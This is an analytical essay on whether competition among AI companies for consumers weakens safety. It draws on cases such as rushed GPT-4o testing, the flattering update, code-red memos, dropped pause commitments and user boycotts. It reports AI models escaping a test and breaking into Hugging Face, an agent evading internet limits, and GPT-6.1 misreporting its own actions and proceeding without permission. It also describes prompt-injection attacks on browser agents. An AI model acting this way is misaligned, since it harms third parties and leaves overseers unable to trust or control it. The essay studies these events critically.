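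Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks and concentrates on more ordinary failures, such as offensive answers and unqualified advice. His main benchmarks also leave out the harm that accidents do to consumers, so firms that exceed the most profitable level of safety may still fall short of what would be best for society. And in his main model, the travel agencies compete with one another but have only one supplier. The paper is good evidence that business customers can create a demand for safety when accidents cost them money, but it is much less useful for judging whether OpenAI would train its models more carefully if Google were weaker.

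### Pressure that does not come from consumers

Microsoft and Netscape competed mainly for browser users, although Microsoft's deeper concern was Windows. AI companies compete for more than consumers, who may not be the most important part of the competition.

Business customers can spend enormous amounts on AI. Nolan repeats a consultant's story about a client that spent half a billion dollars on it in a single month after failing to limit its employees' use. Sensor Tower expected consumers worldwide to spend a little over $4 billion inside AI apps in the first half of 2026, so the client would have spent about an eighth of that in one month. The comparison is rough because it relies on an anecdote and leaves out subscriptions that people buy on the web. Chan and colleagues expect businesses to be harder to win back than consumers, because businesses build their data systems and staff training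 around one supplier. If so, the premise that an early lead lasts fits business customers better, and AI companies have more reason to rush to win them. The businesses in Nolan's article were mostly worried about cost, and Uber had used up its AI budget for the year in four months.

OpenAI and Anthropic have depended on outside investors, while Google can pay for Gemini from its search profits. Investors probably see user numbers as a sign of future income, so consumers may have more influence over OpenAI and Anthropic than their payments alone would give them.

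Researchers can take much of a company's advantage with them when they leave. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and in June 2026 Noam Shazeer, one of the leaders of Gemini, announced that he was joining OpenAI. A company that holds back its best model may therefore worry about how its staff, as well as its users, will react. That worry could also favour caution if the researchers it most wants to keep care about safety.

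Governments increasingly treat AI as a matter of economic and strategic importance, and none thought about Internet Explorer or Siri in quite this way. Bengio and colleagues warn that a country may be reluctant to require safety measures that slow its own companies if it believes other countries are not doing the same.

**AI that speeds up AI research** is the largest difference. A better model can help its developer build the next one, whereas a better browser did little to help Netscape write its successor. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies during a period of such acceleration, which starts when AI automates the programming behind AI research and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company decides how much of its computing power to devote to making its models more capable. Reaching the end first improves a company's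 chance of a commercial prize, but faster progress adds to the risk of a catastrophe that would ruin all three.

In Gan's main scenario, the racing companies finish in 18 months with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule chosen to maximise their joint benefit, they would take 69 months, with a 4.1 percent chance of catastrophe. These numbers are illustrative, not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from earlier work, and set the strength of the contest so that the companies would choose to race at that speed. The useful result is that impatience and each company's disregard for the danger to the others explain less than a tenth of the incentive to go that fast, and the contest for the prize has to supply the rest.

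This model assumes that customers don't affect the companies' final payoff, so the race it describes would continue even without them. In practice, consumers could slow the race, because serving them takes chips away from research, or speed it up, because their subscriptions help pay for more chips.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that participants in a simulated AI race chose the unsafe option more often when they were behind, which suggests that companies trailing their rivals might take the most risks. Google's stricter checks on voice apps and Apple's delay of Siri show that companies do not always behave this way. However, Apple could rely on its phone sales, and a company whose only business is AI has no comparable source of income.

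Competition for consumers probably has a large effect on how an assistant treats its users, including how warm it sounds and what its maker does with their conversations. It probably adds less to the pressure to develop the most powerful models quickly. If the makers of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude stopped competing for the public, they would still compete for business contracts, investors and researchers, and each would still want to be first to build AI that improves itself.

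## Release decisions at AI companies facing rivals

A company that releases a model soon after a rival does may be reacting to the rival or following its own plan, and companies rarely publish their reasons. Internal messages are the best evidence of motive, but outsiders usually see only those that somebody leaked or a court obtained. A company's own statement is more convincing when it admits a mistake than when it praises the company's caution. Unnamed employees may know a great deal, but readers cannot judge whether their jobs gave them access to the facts. A lawsuit contains claims that one side still has to prove.

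| Date | Decision | Rival's move | Evidence that the rival mattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | Microsoft and Google release chatbots | ChatGPT | Internal email, public remarks |
| May 2024 | OpenAI tests GPT-4o for about a week | Google event the next day | Allegation in court |
| April 2025 | OpenAI releases a flattering GPT-4o | None documented | None |
| October 2025 | OpenAI releases a browser with an agent | Similar browser from Perplexity | Timing only |
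| October to December 2025 | OpenAI declares "code orange", then "code red" | Google's Gemini 3, before the second | Internal messages that employees or reporters described |
| February 2026 | Anthropic drops its promise to pause alone | Rivals' general progress | Company statement |
| September 2026 | OpenAI drops GPT-6.1 Astra | None documented | Company says that a related pause hurt it competitively |

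Many specialists believe that competition makes AI more dangerous. Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 kinds of AI risk for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Competitive pressure tied for the highest severity score, 3.49 out of 5, and the experts gave it a 16.6 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if companies and governments carried on as they were. But the category includes races between states, and the figures are expert opinion, so individual companies' decisions are better evidence of how competition for consumers affects safety.

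### The first chatbots

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within weeks Google's managers had declared a "code red", according to the New York Times. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023. The next day Microsoft, which had invested in OpenAI, announced a chatbot for its search engine, Bing. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told The Verge that he wanted people to know Microsoft had made Google "dance".

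The New York Times also obtained an email in which Sam Schillace, a Microsoft executive, told colleagues that it would be a fatal error "to worry about things that can be fixed later". He wrote that the first company with a product wins in the long term, and that a few weeks can make the difference. His reasoning matches the crowding-out argument, including its premises that an early lead lasts and that problems can be fixed later. But the email shows only one executive's view, and it does not establish which tests, if any, Microsoft skipped.

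Schillace was partly right that problems could be fixed after release. Soon after the launch, Bing's chatbot told a reporter that it loved him and that he should leave his wife, and within days Microsoft limited conversations to five questions. He was wrong about Microsoft's lead, since few people now visit its assistant's website and ChatGPT, which launched first, is still ahead.

The New York Times reported that two Google employees who reviewed AI products tried to stop the release of Bard in March 2023 because they thought it made inaccurate and dangerous statements. Google released it anyway and called it an experiment.

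OpenAI announced GPT-4o, a model that could hold spoken conversations, on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. That July, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its tests for catastrophic risks into about a week. Unnamed employees said the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but admitted the launch had been stressful for its staff. The employees were well placed to know how long the tests took, but not necessarily why the company chose 13 May.

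### From months of testing to days

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to examine new models. One person who had tested GPT-4, released in 2023, had been given six months. The newspaper spoke to eight people familiar with the testing and attributed the change to competition. The Decoder noted that OpenAI published a new version of its safety rules shortly after these reports.

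OpenAI said that it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation. This defence is partly reasonable, because a computer can put thousands of questions to a model overnight, so a shorter testing period can still cover as much. But some faults emerge only when people have time to experiment. One former tester told the newspaper that some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities were discovered two months into testing.

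If the sources were right, this is the best evidence that competition shortened testing. But OpenAI was also competing for business customers and investors, and a more capable model would have helped with both, so the evidence does not isolate the effect of competition for consumers.

### The flattering update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and users soon noticed that ChatGPT was praising bad ideas and agreeing with almost anything. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April and published an unusually detailed explanation on 2 May.

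OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, which scores a model's answers and makes the model more likely to give answers like those that scored well. The update added scores based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that people give in ChatGPT. People tend to rate agreeable answers highly, and OpenAI concluded that the new scores had weakened the influence of the older ones, which had limited flattery.

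Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. A specific test for flattery could have given a second warning, but OpenAI had none, so its standard test results looked good. A small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. OpenAI trusted this trial over the testers and later called that the wrong decision.

The explanation mentions no rival or deadline. The testers had already raised their concern, and OpenAI could have acted on it without further work, so delay was not the problem either. The case fits a different part of the crowding-out argument, that a company competing for users has a strong reason to give them what they like. Here, doing so made the product less safe. A monopolist might have used the same ratings, though it would have had less to gain from them.

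OpenAI succeeded in making its assistant flatter users less. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk et al., 2026) compared GPT-4o with its successor, GPT-5, released in August 2025. Another language model played a user drifting into delusion or conspiracy theories, and research assistants graded ChatGPT's replies over 20-turn conversations. In the ordinary chat window, GPT-4o showed about three times as much harmful behaviour per reply as GPT-5, counting flattery, escalation, bad advice and support for delusions. GPT-5 still flattered users and seldom contradicted them. The comparison used only 14 opening prompts and did not test the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had withdrawn in April 2025.

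The same study found that the models behaved differently in the chat window than in the developer interface, where researchers normally run their tests. One model also reversed its behaviour between two tests run two months apart through that interface. An outside tester may therefore be measuring behaviour that ordinary users never encounter, which makes safety even harder for buyers to judge.

### From "code orange" to "code red"

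Some users disliked GPT-5's restraint, and many protested when OpenAI removed GPT-4o. Four employees with access to OpenAI's internal messages told The New York Times that Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "code orange" in October 2025. Turley wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer chatbot was not connecting with users. He linked to a list of goals that included raising daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year.

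This message is the most direct evidence in any of these cases that competition for consumers worked against safety. It comes from an internal document, as relayed by employees, and the pressure it describes came from ChatGPT's users. In November OpenAI released GPT-5.1, which it described as warmer and more conversational. Warmth can make a model less accurate, as the experiment described earlier found, but it does not have to. The message shows that OpenAI was under pressure, but not that it gave up any particular protection.

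Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November, and reviewers thought it better than ChatGPT at many tasks. About two weeks later Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declared a "code red" in a memo that the Wall Street Journal and The Information described. He told staff to improve ChatGPT's speed, reliability and personalisation, and to delay work on advertising, shopping and health agents, and a daily news summary.

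In this case, competition mostly crowded out work on other products, and OpenAI even postponed a source of income. The reports do not mention any order to postpone safety work, and users would have welcomed better reliability. However, the Wall Street Journal also reported that Altman wanted "better use of user signals". Signals of this kind had produced the flattering update eight months earlier. OpenAI could have used them more carefully the second time.

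On 11 December OpenAI released GPT-5.2. According to the Wall Street Journal, executives had turned down some employees' requests for more time to improve it. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's products, said the model had been in development for many months and the code red was not the reason for the date. Both accounts can be true, since a company can plan a release for months and still refuse to delay it because a rival has just pulled ahead.

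### What the Raine family alleges

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT about his distress. His parents sued OpenAI that August. They allege that the company moved the launch of GPT-4o forward to 13 May 2024 after learning that Google would present new Gemini features the next day, and that it compressed months of planned safety testing into one week.

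The Washington Post's report supports the claim about the week of testing. The two accounts may not be fully independent, because the report came out a year before the lawsuit and the family's lawyers could have relied on it. The claim that Google's event determined the date needs evidence from inside OpenAI, such as emails or testimony. OpenAI has denied responsibility for the death. It told the court that Raine had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

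OpenAI could have changed ChatGPT's behaviour at any point in the nearly 11 months between the launch and Raine's death, so even if the family proves that OpenAI rushed the release, that may not have been the most important factor. An extra month of testing might have revealed the danger, but so might monitoring how people used the product. Companies can only fix faults they notice, so the case seriously challenges the idea that they can safely leave faults until after release.

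The family later also alleged that OpenAI relaxed its rules on conversations about suicide in 2024 and again in early 2025 to keep people using ChatGPT. If a court accepted this, it would be stronger evidence than the launch date that competition for attention had weakened protections for users, although a company that earns money from attention would want more of it even without rivals.

### Agents that read hostile web pages

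Some browsers now include an AI agent that can read a page and act on it, such as by filling in a form or answering an email. The agent receives the text of the page along with its user's request, and it cannot reliably tell the two apart. An attacker can therefore hide instructions in a page, perhaps as white text on a white background, and the agent may follow them. Security researchers call this prompt injection. The page isolation that Chrome pioneered gives little protection, because the agent can move between all the sites where its user is logged in.

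Perplexity, a small AI search company, released Comet, a browser with an AI assistant that can act for the user, in July 2025. A month later Brave, which makes a competing browser, demonstrated that a comment on the discussion site Reddit could make Comet fetch a login code from the user's email and post it publicly. OpenAI released its own browser, Atlas, in October. Its head of security, Dane Stuckey, wrote at the launch that prompt injection, the kind of attack Brave had demonstrated, was still an "unsolved security problem".

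OpenAI therefore knew about the danger of prompt injection, told the public and released the browser anyway. That looks like competition crowding out safety, but there is a good counterargument. OpenAI later compared prompt injection to online scams and said it was unlikely ever to be completely solved. If so, a company that waited for a complete solution would never release an agent. The harder decision is how far to reduce the risk before release and how many people to expose to the remaining risk.

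Anthropic and Google took different approaches to releasing their browser agents. In August 2025 Anthropic released its agent to only 1,000 subscribers. In its tests, attacks succeeded 23.6 percent of the time without new protections and 11.2 percent of the time with them. At the lower rate, an agent that encountered ten attacks would have about a 70 percent chance of falling for at least one, if the attacks were independent. Anthropic had opened the agent to all paying subscribers by December. That month Google published the design of its own agent, which included a second model that checks the agent's actions without reading the web page. Google released the agent in January 2026.

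The order of these releases fits the crowding-out argument fairly well. Google, which already had most of the world's browser users, moved last, after Perplexity and OpenAI, which had almost none. But Anthropic had no browser either, and it was more cautious than Perplexity and OpenAI. Nobody has published internal messages about the release dates, so the timing is the only evidence that competition played a role.

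By autumn 2026 companies were offering agents that could act without waiting for a request. OpenAI's Dots can send email and make purchases through whatever accounts a user connects, according to Fortune. OpenAI launched Dots in September for its more expensive plans and opened it to people paying $20 a month on 2 December. Between those launches, Meta announced that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts with its competing agent, Muse. Meta's growth gave OpenAI a reason to hurry, but OpenAI may have planned to expand in stages all along. Starting with fewer customers also limits how many people a fault can harm.

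### Safety promises that depend on rivals

Large AI companies publish rules for handling dangerous capabilities. A typical rule requires stronger safeguards once a model could, for example, help someone carry out a serious cyberattack. In April 2025 OpenAI added a provision to its rules, which it calls the Preparedness Framework, for the case where a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said that it might then adjust its own requirements, but that it would first:

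1. confirm that the risks had really changed
2. announce the adjustment publicly
3. judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
4. keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

Anthropic's rules had contained a similar provision since 2024, with a clearer explanation. If another company has already released a dangerous system, criminals can use that one, so a second company adds little danger by relaxing its own safeguards. The same reasoning applied to the earlier worked example, in which some of the expected harm moved to the rival along with the users.

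A rival's model can justify relaxing safeguards only if the two systems are close substitutes. The rival's model may be harder to get, worse at the dangerous task, or withdrawn after a few weeks. The company that wants to relax its safeguards also decides whether the conditions for doing so hold, and it has a commercial interest in finding that they do.

If OpenAI's safeguards scored eight out of ten and a rival released a model whose safeguards scored four, the provision would let OpenAI lower its own to just above four. OpenAI could not drop below the rival, so the provision does not by itself start an endless decline, but it would allow the least careful company to determine the standard for everyone else.

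Fortune (2025) reported that critics immediately objected to the provision. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online essay, made the broader complaint that the rules were so vague about how sure OpenAI had to be that they weren't "much of a commitment". In September 2026, however, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that its new Astra model had reached the company's highest threshold for cyberattacks and needed stronger safeguards before release.

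In February 2026, Anthropic went further than OpenAI's provision. It removed from its rules a promise, made in 2023, not to train models beyond certain levels of capability until it had suitable safeguards, even if it had to stop alone. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it made little sense for the company to bind itself unilaterally while competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic also argued that if careful developers paused and careless ones did not, the careless ones would set the pace, and the world could become less safe. It kept a weaker promise to consider delay if it was leading the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant.

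Chris Painter of METR, an organisation that tests AI models, worried that without fixed thresholds the danger might grow gradually and never set off an alarm. Anthropic also changed its rules because of what rivals might do. If every company reasons this way, each can cite the others to justify changing its rules, even if none has yet behaved badly. OpenAI's provision partly avoids this weakness because it applies only after a rival has released something dangerous.

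The pressure in this case probably had little to do with consumers. The promise was about the training of very capable models, which the public doesn't see, and Kaplan talked about the pace of research. The company would have faced much the same choice if it had sold only to businesses.

### The model that OpenAI did not release

In July 2026, some of OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited this incident and early signs of how capable Astra was as the company's reasons for slowing down in August. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models and moved resources to safety.

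The new precautions used computing power that OpenAI also needed for its customers. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the overhead of the new monitoring at about 20 percent. If each task needs 20 percent more computing, the same chips can do about 17 percent less work. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported that OpenAI released Astra in early September and that demand was so high that the company stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan.

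Later that month another agent got around the limits on its internet access, and OpenAI paused training again. On 28 September, the company cancelled the release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported that OpenAI had been aiming for an October launch in ChatGPT and its programming tool, Codex. The model was better than its predecessor at long tasks and writing, but it was less honest with users about what it had done and more likely to go ahead without asking permission, even when that might be unsafe. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*.

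OpenAI's decision is the clearest case of a leading AI company giving up a planned release for safety while it had strong rivals. Unlike Apple when it delayed Siri, OpenAI had no phone business to fund it. A public statement named the model and its faults, which is better evidence than a general claim to be careful.

The delay may have hurt OpenAI less than it seemed. The company released GPT-6.2 on 17 November, two and a half to seven weeks after the planned October launch. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on deception, one of the two areas in which GPT-6.1 had become worse. ChatGPT's share of web visits was higher in October than in May, so there is no obvious sign that users left. OpenAI also had less to lose by postponing a new product because it had recently turned subscribers away for lack of chips.

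OpenAI's leaders say that slowing down hurt the company. In September, Altman said that putting more effort into safety would have a cost, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026). In November, he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that the September pause had come "at a real competitive cost", and they called for shared rules so that cautious companies would not fall behind. The remark, quoted in Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), gives no figure. OpenAI has an interest in stressing the harm to its business, because doing so makes it look responsible and supports its case for rules that would also bind its rivals. The claim is still plausible, since a pause in training also delays every later model.

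The company had several reasons to be cautious that September. Former researchers had issued public warnings, some employees had resigned, and the companies' executives were due at the White House the day after the announcement. The model's faults also mattered to customers, who could detect at least some of them. Someone who lets an agent use their email will eventually discover that it lies about what it sent, so the company could expect to lose trust by releasing the model.

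Outside experts welcomed OpenAI's decision to halt a rollout but did not want to rely on such decisions. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of Oxford University called for independent oversight so that outsiders can find out how a company reached its conclusion. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, found it peculiar that anyone debated the matter, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car with brakes that sometimes fail.

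Anthropic has also held back. It said it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). The delay lasted six weeks and did not follow an accident, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report. Anthropic had already removed its promise to pause, so it was still willing to wait without one, but removing the promise left the decision and the length of the delay entirely to the company.

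### Models that stay inside the companies

By November 2026, some employees of OpenAI and Anthropic doubted that their companies could safely release their strongest models. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. Some employees wanted to use such models only inside the companies, and others wanted to stop training new ones. Employees also feared that executives would put profit before safety. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back even if that hurt the company.

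The sources are unnamed, but there are many, and neither company denied that the debate was taking place. In *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, Mills lists commercial pressures other than public demand, including the companies' plans to sell shares on the stock market, the need to earn a return on enormous investments, and cheaper rivals that publish their models' weights. A company preparing to sell shares has a reason to keep improving its models even if consumers are satisfied with the current one.

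Keeping a model inside the company would remove the pressure to get it to consumers quickly, but it would not remove the danger. Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, said that companies often run their newest models internally before much safety testing and without the usual safeguards. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that OpenAI had deliberately left safeguards off during the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic's models also ran without the monitoring the company applies to public use when they hacked three companies during tests.

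Testers can have a good reason to switch off a model's safeguards, because they learn little about how well a model could carry out an attack if it refuses to try. The companies' mistake was failing to contain the models and to notice what they were doing. Consumers weren't waiting for the results of those tests, and the victims were other companies. Competition for consumers can shorten product testing, but some of the most serious failures of 2026 happened before there was a product to release.

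## What users of AI assistants reward

Competition for users makes AI companies more careful only if users prefer careful companies. A dispute over military contracts in February 2026 was close to a natural test of that preference. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to phase out Anthropic's technology. Hours later, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (2026).

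### A rise of 295 percent in a day

Sensor Tower estimated that American deletions of the ChatGPT app rose 295 percent from Friday to Saturday, according to *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026). Claude reached first place in Apple's American App Store that Saturday.

The percentage compares one day with the day before, so it doesn't show how many people left. If one user in 1,000 deletes the app on a normal day, about four in 1,000 would have done so that Saturday. Uninstalls averaged three times their usual level from Saturday to Tuesday, so 12 users in 1,000 would have deleted the app over those four days instead of the usual four. ChatGPT would have lost an extra 0.8 percent of its users, and some of those could have kept using its website.

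Figures for actual use also point to a small loss. ChatGPT's daily users in the United States fell by 13 percent on Saturday and another 5 percent on Sunday, but they were only 2 percent below the previous week, so most of the fall was probably the usual weekend dip. According to the OECD's AI-generated summary *Public Boycott of OpenAI After Pentagon AI Deal Raises Military AI Ethics* (2026), a boycott campaign called QuitGPT mobilised more than 1.5 million people. The Missouri television station KQ2 reported that ChatGPT had recently passed 900 million weekly users, so it would have lost only about one user in 600 even if everyone in the campaign had left.

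Because ChatGPT's mobile audience was 60 times as large as Claude's, a small loss for ChatGPT could be a large gain for Claude. If 0.8 percent of ChatGPT's audience had moved to Claude, Claude's audience would have grown by 48 percent. Claude's first place in the App Store also exaggerates the change, because the ranking reflects recent downloads and people who already have ChatGPT don't need to download it again.

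### How long the shift lasted

Claude kept its gains for at least six months. Apptopia's monthly brief *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026) estimates Claude's share of daily chatbot app users in the United States at 1.5 percent in January and 13.1 percent in April. A later brief, *GenAI Chatbots* (2026), puts the share at 16.6 percent in July and 14.4 percent in August. Downloads in August were 57 percent below their March high, so the rush of new users had ended, but many people were still using the app.

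The number of people paying for Claude rose by roughly 75 percent between January and mid-May, according to data on card payments by about 28 million Americans cited in The Next Web's *Claude is winning over paying consumers in a market ChatGPT has owned* (2026). The growth continued after a spike in March.

How much of this growth came from the dispute is much harder to determine. Claude's American downloads rose by 37 percent on the Friday and 51 percent on the Saturday, and the dispute explains that jump better than anything else that weekend. But ChatGPT had been losing users to competitors for months. Apptopia reported in March that ChatGPT's share of daily app users in the United States fell from 57 percent in August 2025 to 42 percent in February 2026, mostly to Gemini's benefit.

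Claude's reputation had also been improving for some time, particularly among programmers. Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou (2026), in *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement*, classified Reddit posts about AI assistants. Between late 2023 and late 2025, the share of posts about Anthropic's models that were positive rose from roughly 20 to 35 percent, and the negative share fell from 49 to 27 percent. Much of the praise was for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The dispute probably made many people try Claude, but whether they stayed probably depended more on the quality of the product.

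Few of them seem to have given up ChatGPT. In May, 65.8 percent of the people using Claude's app also used ChatGPT's, up from 58.3 percent in January, and Apptopia concluded that Claude was not taking ChatGPT's mobile users. Subscription data show a slightly different pattern. YipitData's *ChatGPT Subscribers Paying for Claude Had Lower Retention* followed Americans who were paying for ChatGPT in December 2025. Six months later, 72.5 percent of those who had also been paying for Claude still paid for ChatGPT, compared with 80.4 percent of the others. The Claude subscribers had chosen it before the dispute began, so their cancellations are weak evidence of a protest.

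### A stand on weapons and a safer product

Anthropic claims that its mission and its commercial interests agree. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) takes the optimistic view that the surge in users makes this claim more believable than critics had assumed. This view has some merit. Anthropic gave up a contract worth up to $200 million, which is far more convincing than a slogan, and consumers rewarded it to some extent.

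However, the refusal didn't make Claude any safer for the people who downloaded it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did say that AI systems were "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). But someone planning a holiday with Claude was using the same assistant on Sunday as on Thursday, and it was just as likely to give bad advice.

Users can't have been comparing OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms very closely. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* reported that the Pentagon had accepted limits in OpenAI's agreement similar to the ones Anthropic wanted. Altman said the agreement prohibited domestic mass surveillance and made humans responsible for the use of force. He may have overstated how firm those limits were, but few people deleting an app would have been able to tell. They were responding to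 a public quarrel in which OpenAI had taken Anthropic's place after Anthropic defied the government.

Anthropic had also dropped its promise to pause training that month. That decision had more to do with the safety of future models than the military contract did, but Claude still rose to first place.

### What people say they would pay

Researchers can survey users about safety features directly. For *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, Zou (2026) surveyed 1,999 American adults who used AI assistants. She recruited them online in June 2026 and weighted their answers to match the age and education of AI users in general. Zou works at Profound, a company that helps brands appear in chatbots' answers.

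Each person made six choices between two imaginary subscriptions, with the option of taking neither. The subscriptions differed in price and in whether humans reviewed the conversations, whether the company trained its models on them, and whether answers contained sponsored content. Because Zou varied all four at random, she could estimate the effect of each separately. An extra dollar a month made people about 1 percentage point less likely to choose a subscription, and human review made them 11.6 points less likely. The monthly price cut that would make up for human review is the second effect divided by the first, or $11.20 in the full calculation.

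| What users would pay to avoid | Average per month | Tasks that aren't sensitive | Highly sensitive tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human review of conversations | $11.20 | $9.45 | $15.24 |
| Sponsored content in answers | $6.46 | little change | little change |
| Training on conversations | $2.97 | $2.42 | $4.35 |

The order of the three is more believable than the dollar amounts. The amounts add up to $20.63 a month, more than the $20 price of Claude's cheapest paid plan, and survey respondents didn't have to pay anything. Only 18 percent had ever bought a plan for better privacy. Part of the gap may exist because companies rarely sell privacy separately, but people also tend to say they would pay more than they actually would. The calculation leaves out answers in which people chose neither subscription, so it describes only those willing to choose a plan.

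The survey also told people exactly what each subscription did, but in real life about 60 percent of them didn't know whether their assistant trained on their conversations. They disliked human review most, yet there was little sign that it drove customers away from voice assistants in 2019.

### Bidding for a privacy label

*The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (Erlei, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that used small amounts of real money, with 50 coins worth $1. Its 610 participants chose between an ordinary basket of products worth 20 coins and an AI-personalised basket worth 35. To use the AI, participants had to hand over personal data, which might leak to a seller that would then charge them 30 coins more. For comparison, some participants faced a lottery for the same surcharge, with no leak.

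When participants knew that the chance of a leak was 30 percent, about half used the AI, as did about half of the lottery group. When participants knew only that the chance was between 10 and 50 percent, 56 percent of the lottery group used the AI, compared with 42 percent of those whose preferences might leak and 34 percent of those whose age, gender and income might leak. Vague privacy risks put people off more than known ones, and users of real assistants nearly always face vague risks.

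Participants could then bid up to 30 coins for a label that guaranteed a safe AI in a second round. The computer drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much bought the label at that price. Bidding less than the label was worth therefore saved nothing and risked missing out on it. The chance of a leak was 30 percent, so the label saved someone who used the AI an average of 9 coins (0.3 × 30). People who had used the AI in the first round bid 17.3 coins, or about 35 cents.

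Erlei and colleagues see this as demand for trustworthy labels, but the lottery group weakens that conclusion. Its members had no privacy at stake, yet they bid about as much to avoid the surcharge, so people may mostly have been paying for certainty. Random bids would also have averaged 15 coins. The better evidence that privacy mattered is that participants raised their bids by about 3 coins after learning that their data had leaked, while those who had lost the lottery hardly changed theirs.

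A label that shoppers trusted could therefore help a careful company, particularly after a scandal. The label in the experiment was always accurate, but Apple's privacy labels for apps rely on what developers declare and have often not matched the apps' actual policies.

### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

In August 2025 some ChatGPT users campaigned to keep a model that OpenAI considered partly harmful. OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 on 7 August and listed a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" among the improvements. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users. Kirgis and colleagues recount that in October Altman promised a new version with a personality closer to what people had liked about GPT-4o.

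Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 posts from nine days that August. About 27 percent expressed attachment to the model, often seeing it as a friend, and 13 percent described depending on it for work. One user credited it with saving them from anxiety and depression. Others objected mainly to losing the choice, and one compared OpenAI to a tyrannical parent who snatches away a child's plate.

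Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026 and sorted them with GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the disputed model. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37 percent mentioned trust or a continuing relationship, 31 percent its style or the quality of its answers, and 29 percent users' rights. (Each post could count towards two reasons.)

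Some of these people wanted nothing harmful. A writer who had spent months learning to work with GPT-4o lost a useful tool without warning, and OpenAI could have avoided much of the anger by giving notice. But the warmth that many users missed and the reliance that OpenAI wanted to reduce probably came largely from the same behaviour, so it would have been hard to restore the warmth without the reliance.

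The protesters also objected to a safety measure that they could notice in use. In September 2025 OpenAI said it would send some sensitive conversations to a different model, regardless of which one the user had chosen. OpenAI saw this as protection for people in distress, but for users who had confided in GPT-4o for months, it meant that an unfamiliar model took over halfway through a conversation.

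The campaign was vocal but involved a small share of users. The posts Wu studied came from 6,270 accounts, or roughly one for every 130,000 of the 810 million or so monthly users ChatGPT had at the time, according to Fortune. A hashtag that calls for keeping a model also attracts few people who want it retired. The Reddit study gives somewhat broader evidence, since Rahimzadeh and colleagues found a similar backlash against GPT-5 and a recovery when OpenAI released the warmer GPT-5.1.

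OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after about two weeks' notice. The protests grew larger than ever, but this time the company went ahead, even though it had more competition than in August. Pressure from users evidently didn't decide the matter alone. The protesters may also have been unlikely to leave, since only 2.3 percent of the posts were mainly about alternatives and many people insisted that nothing could replace GPT-4o.

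### Selling an assistant without adverts

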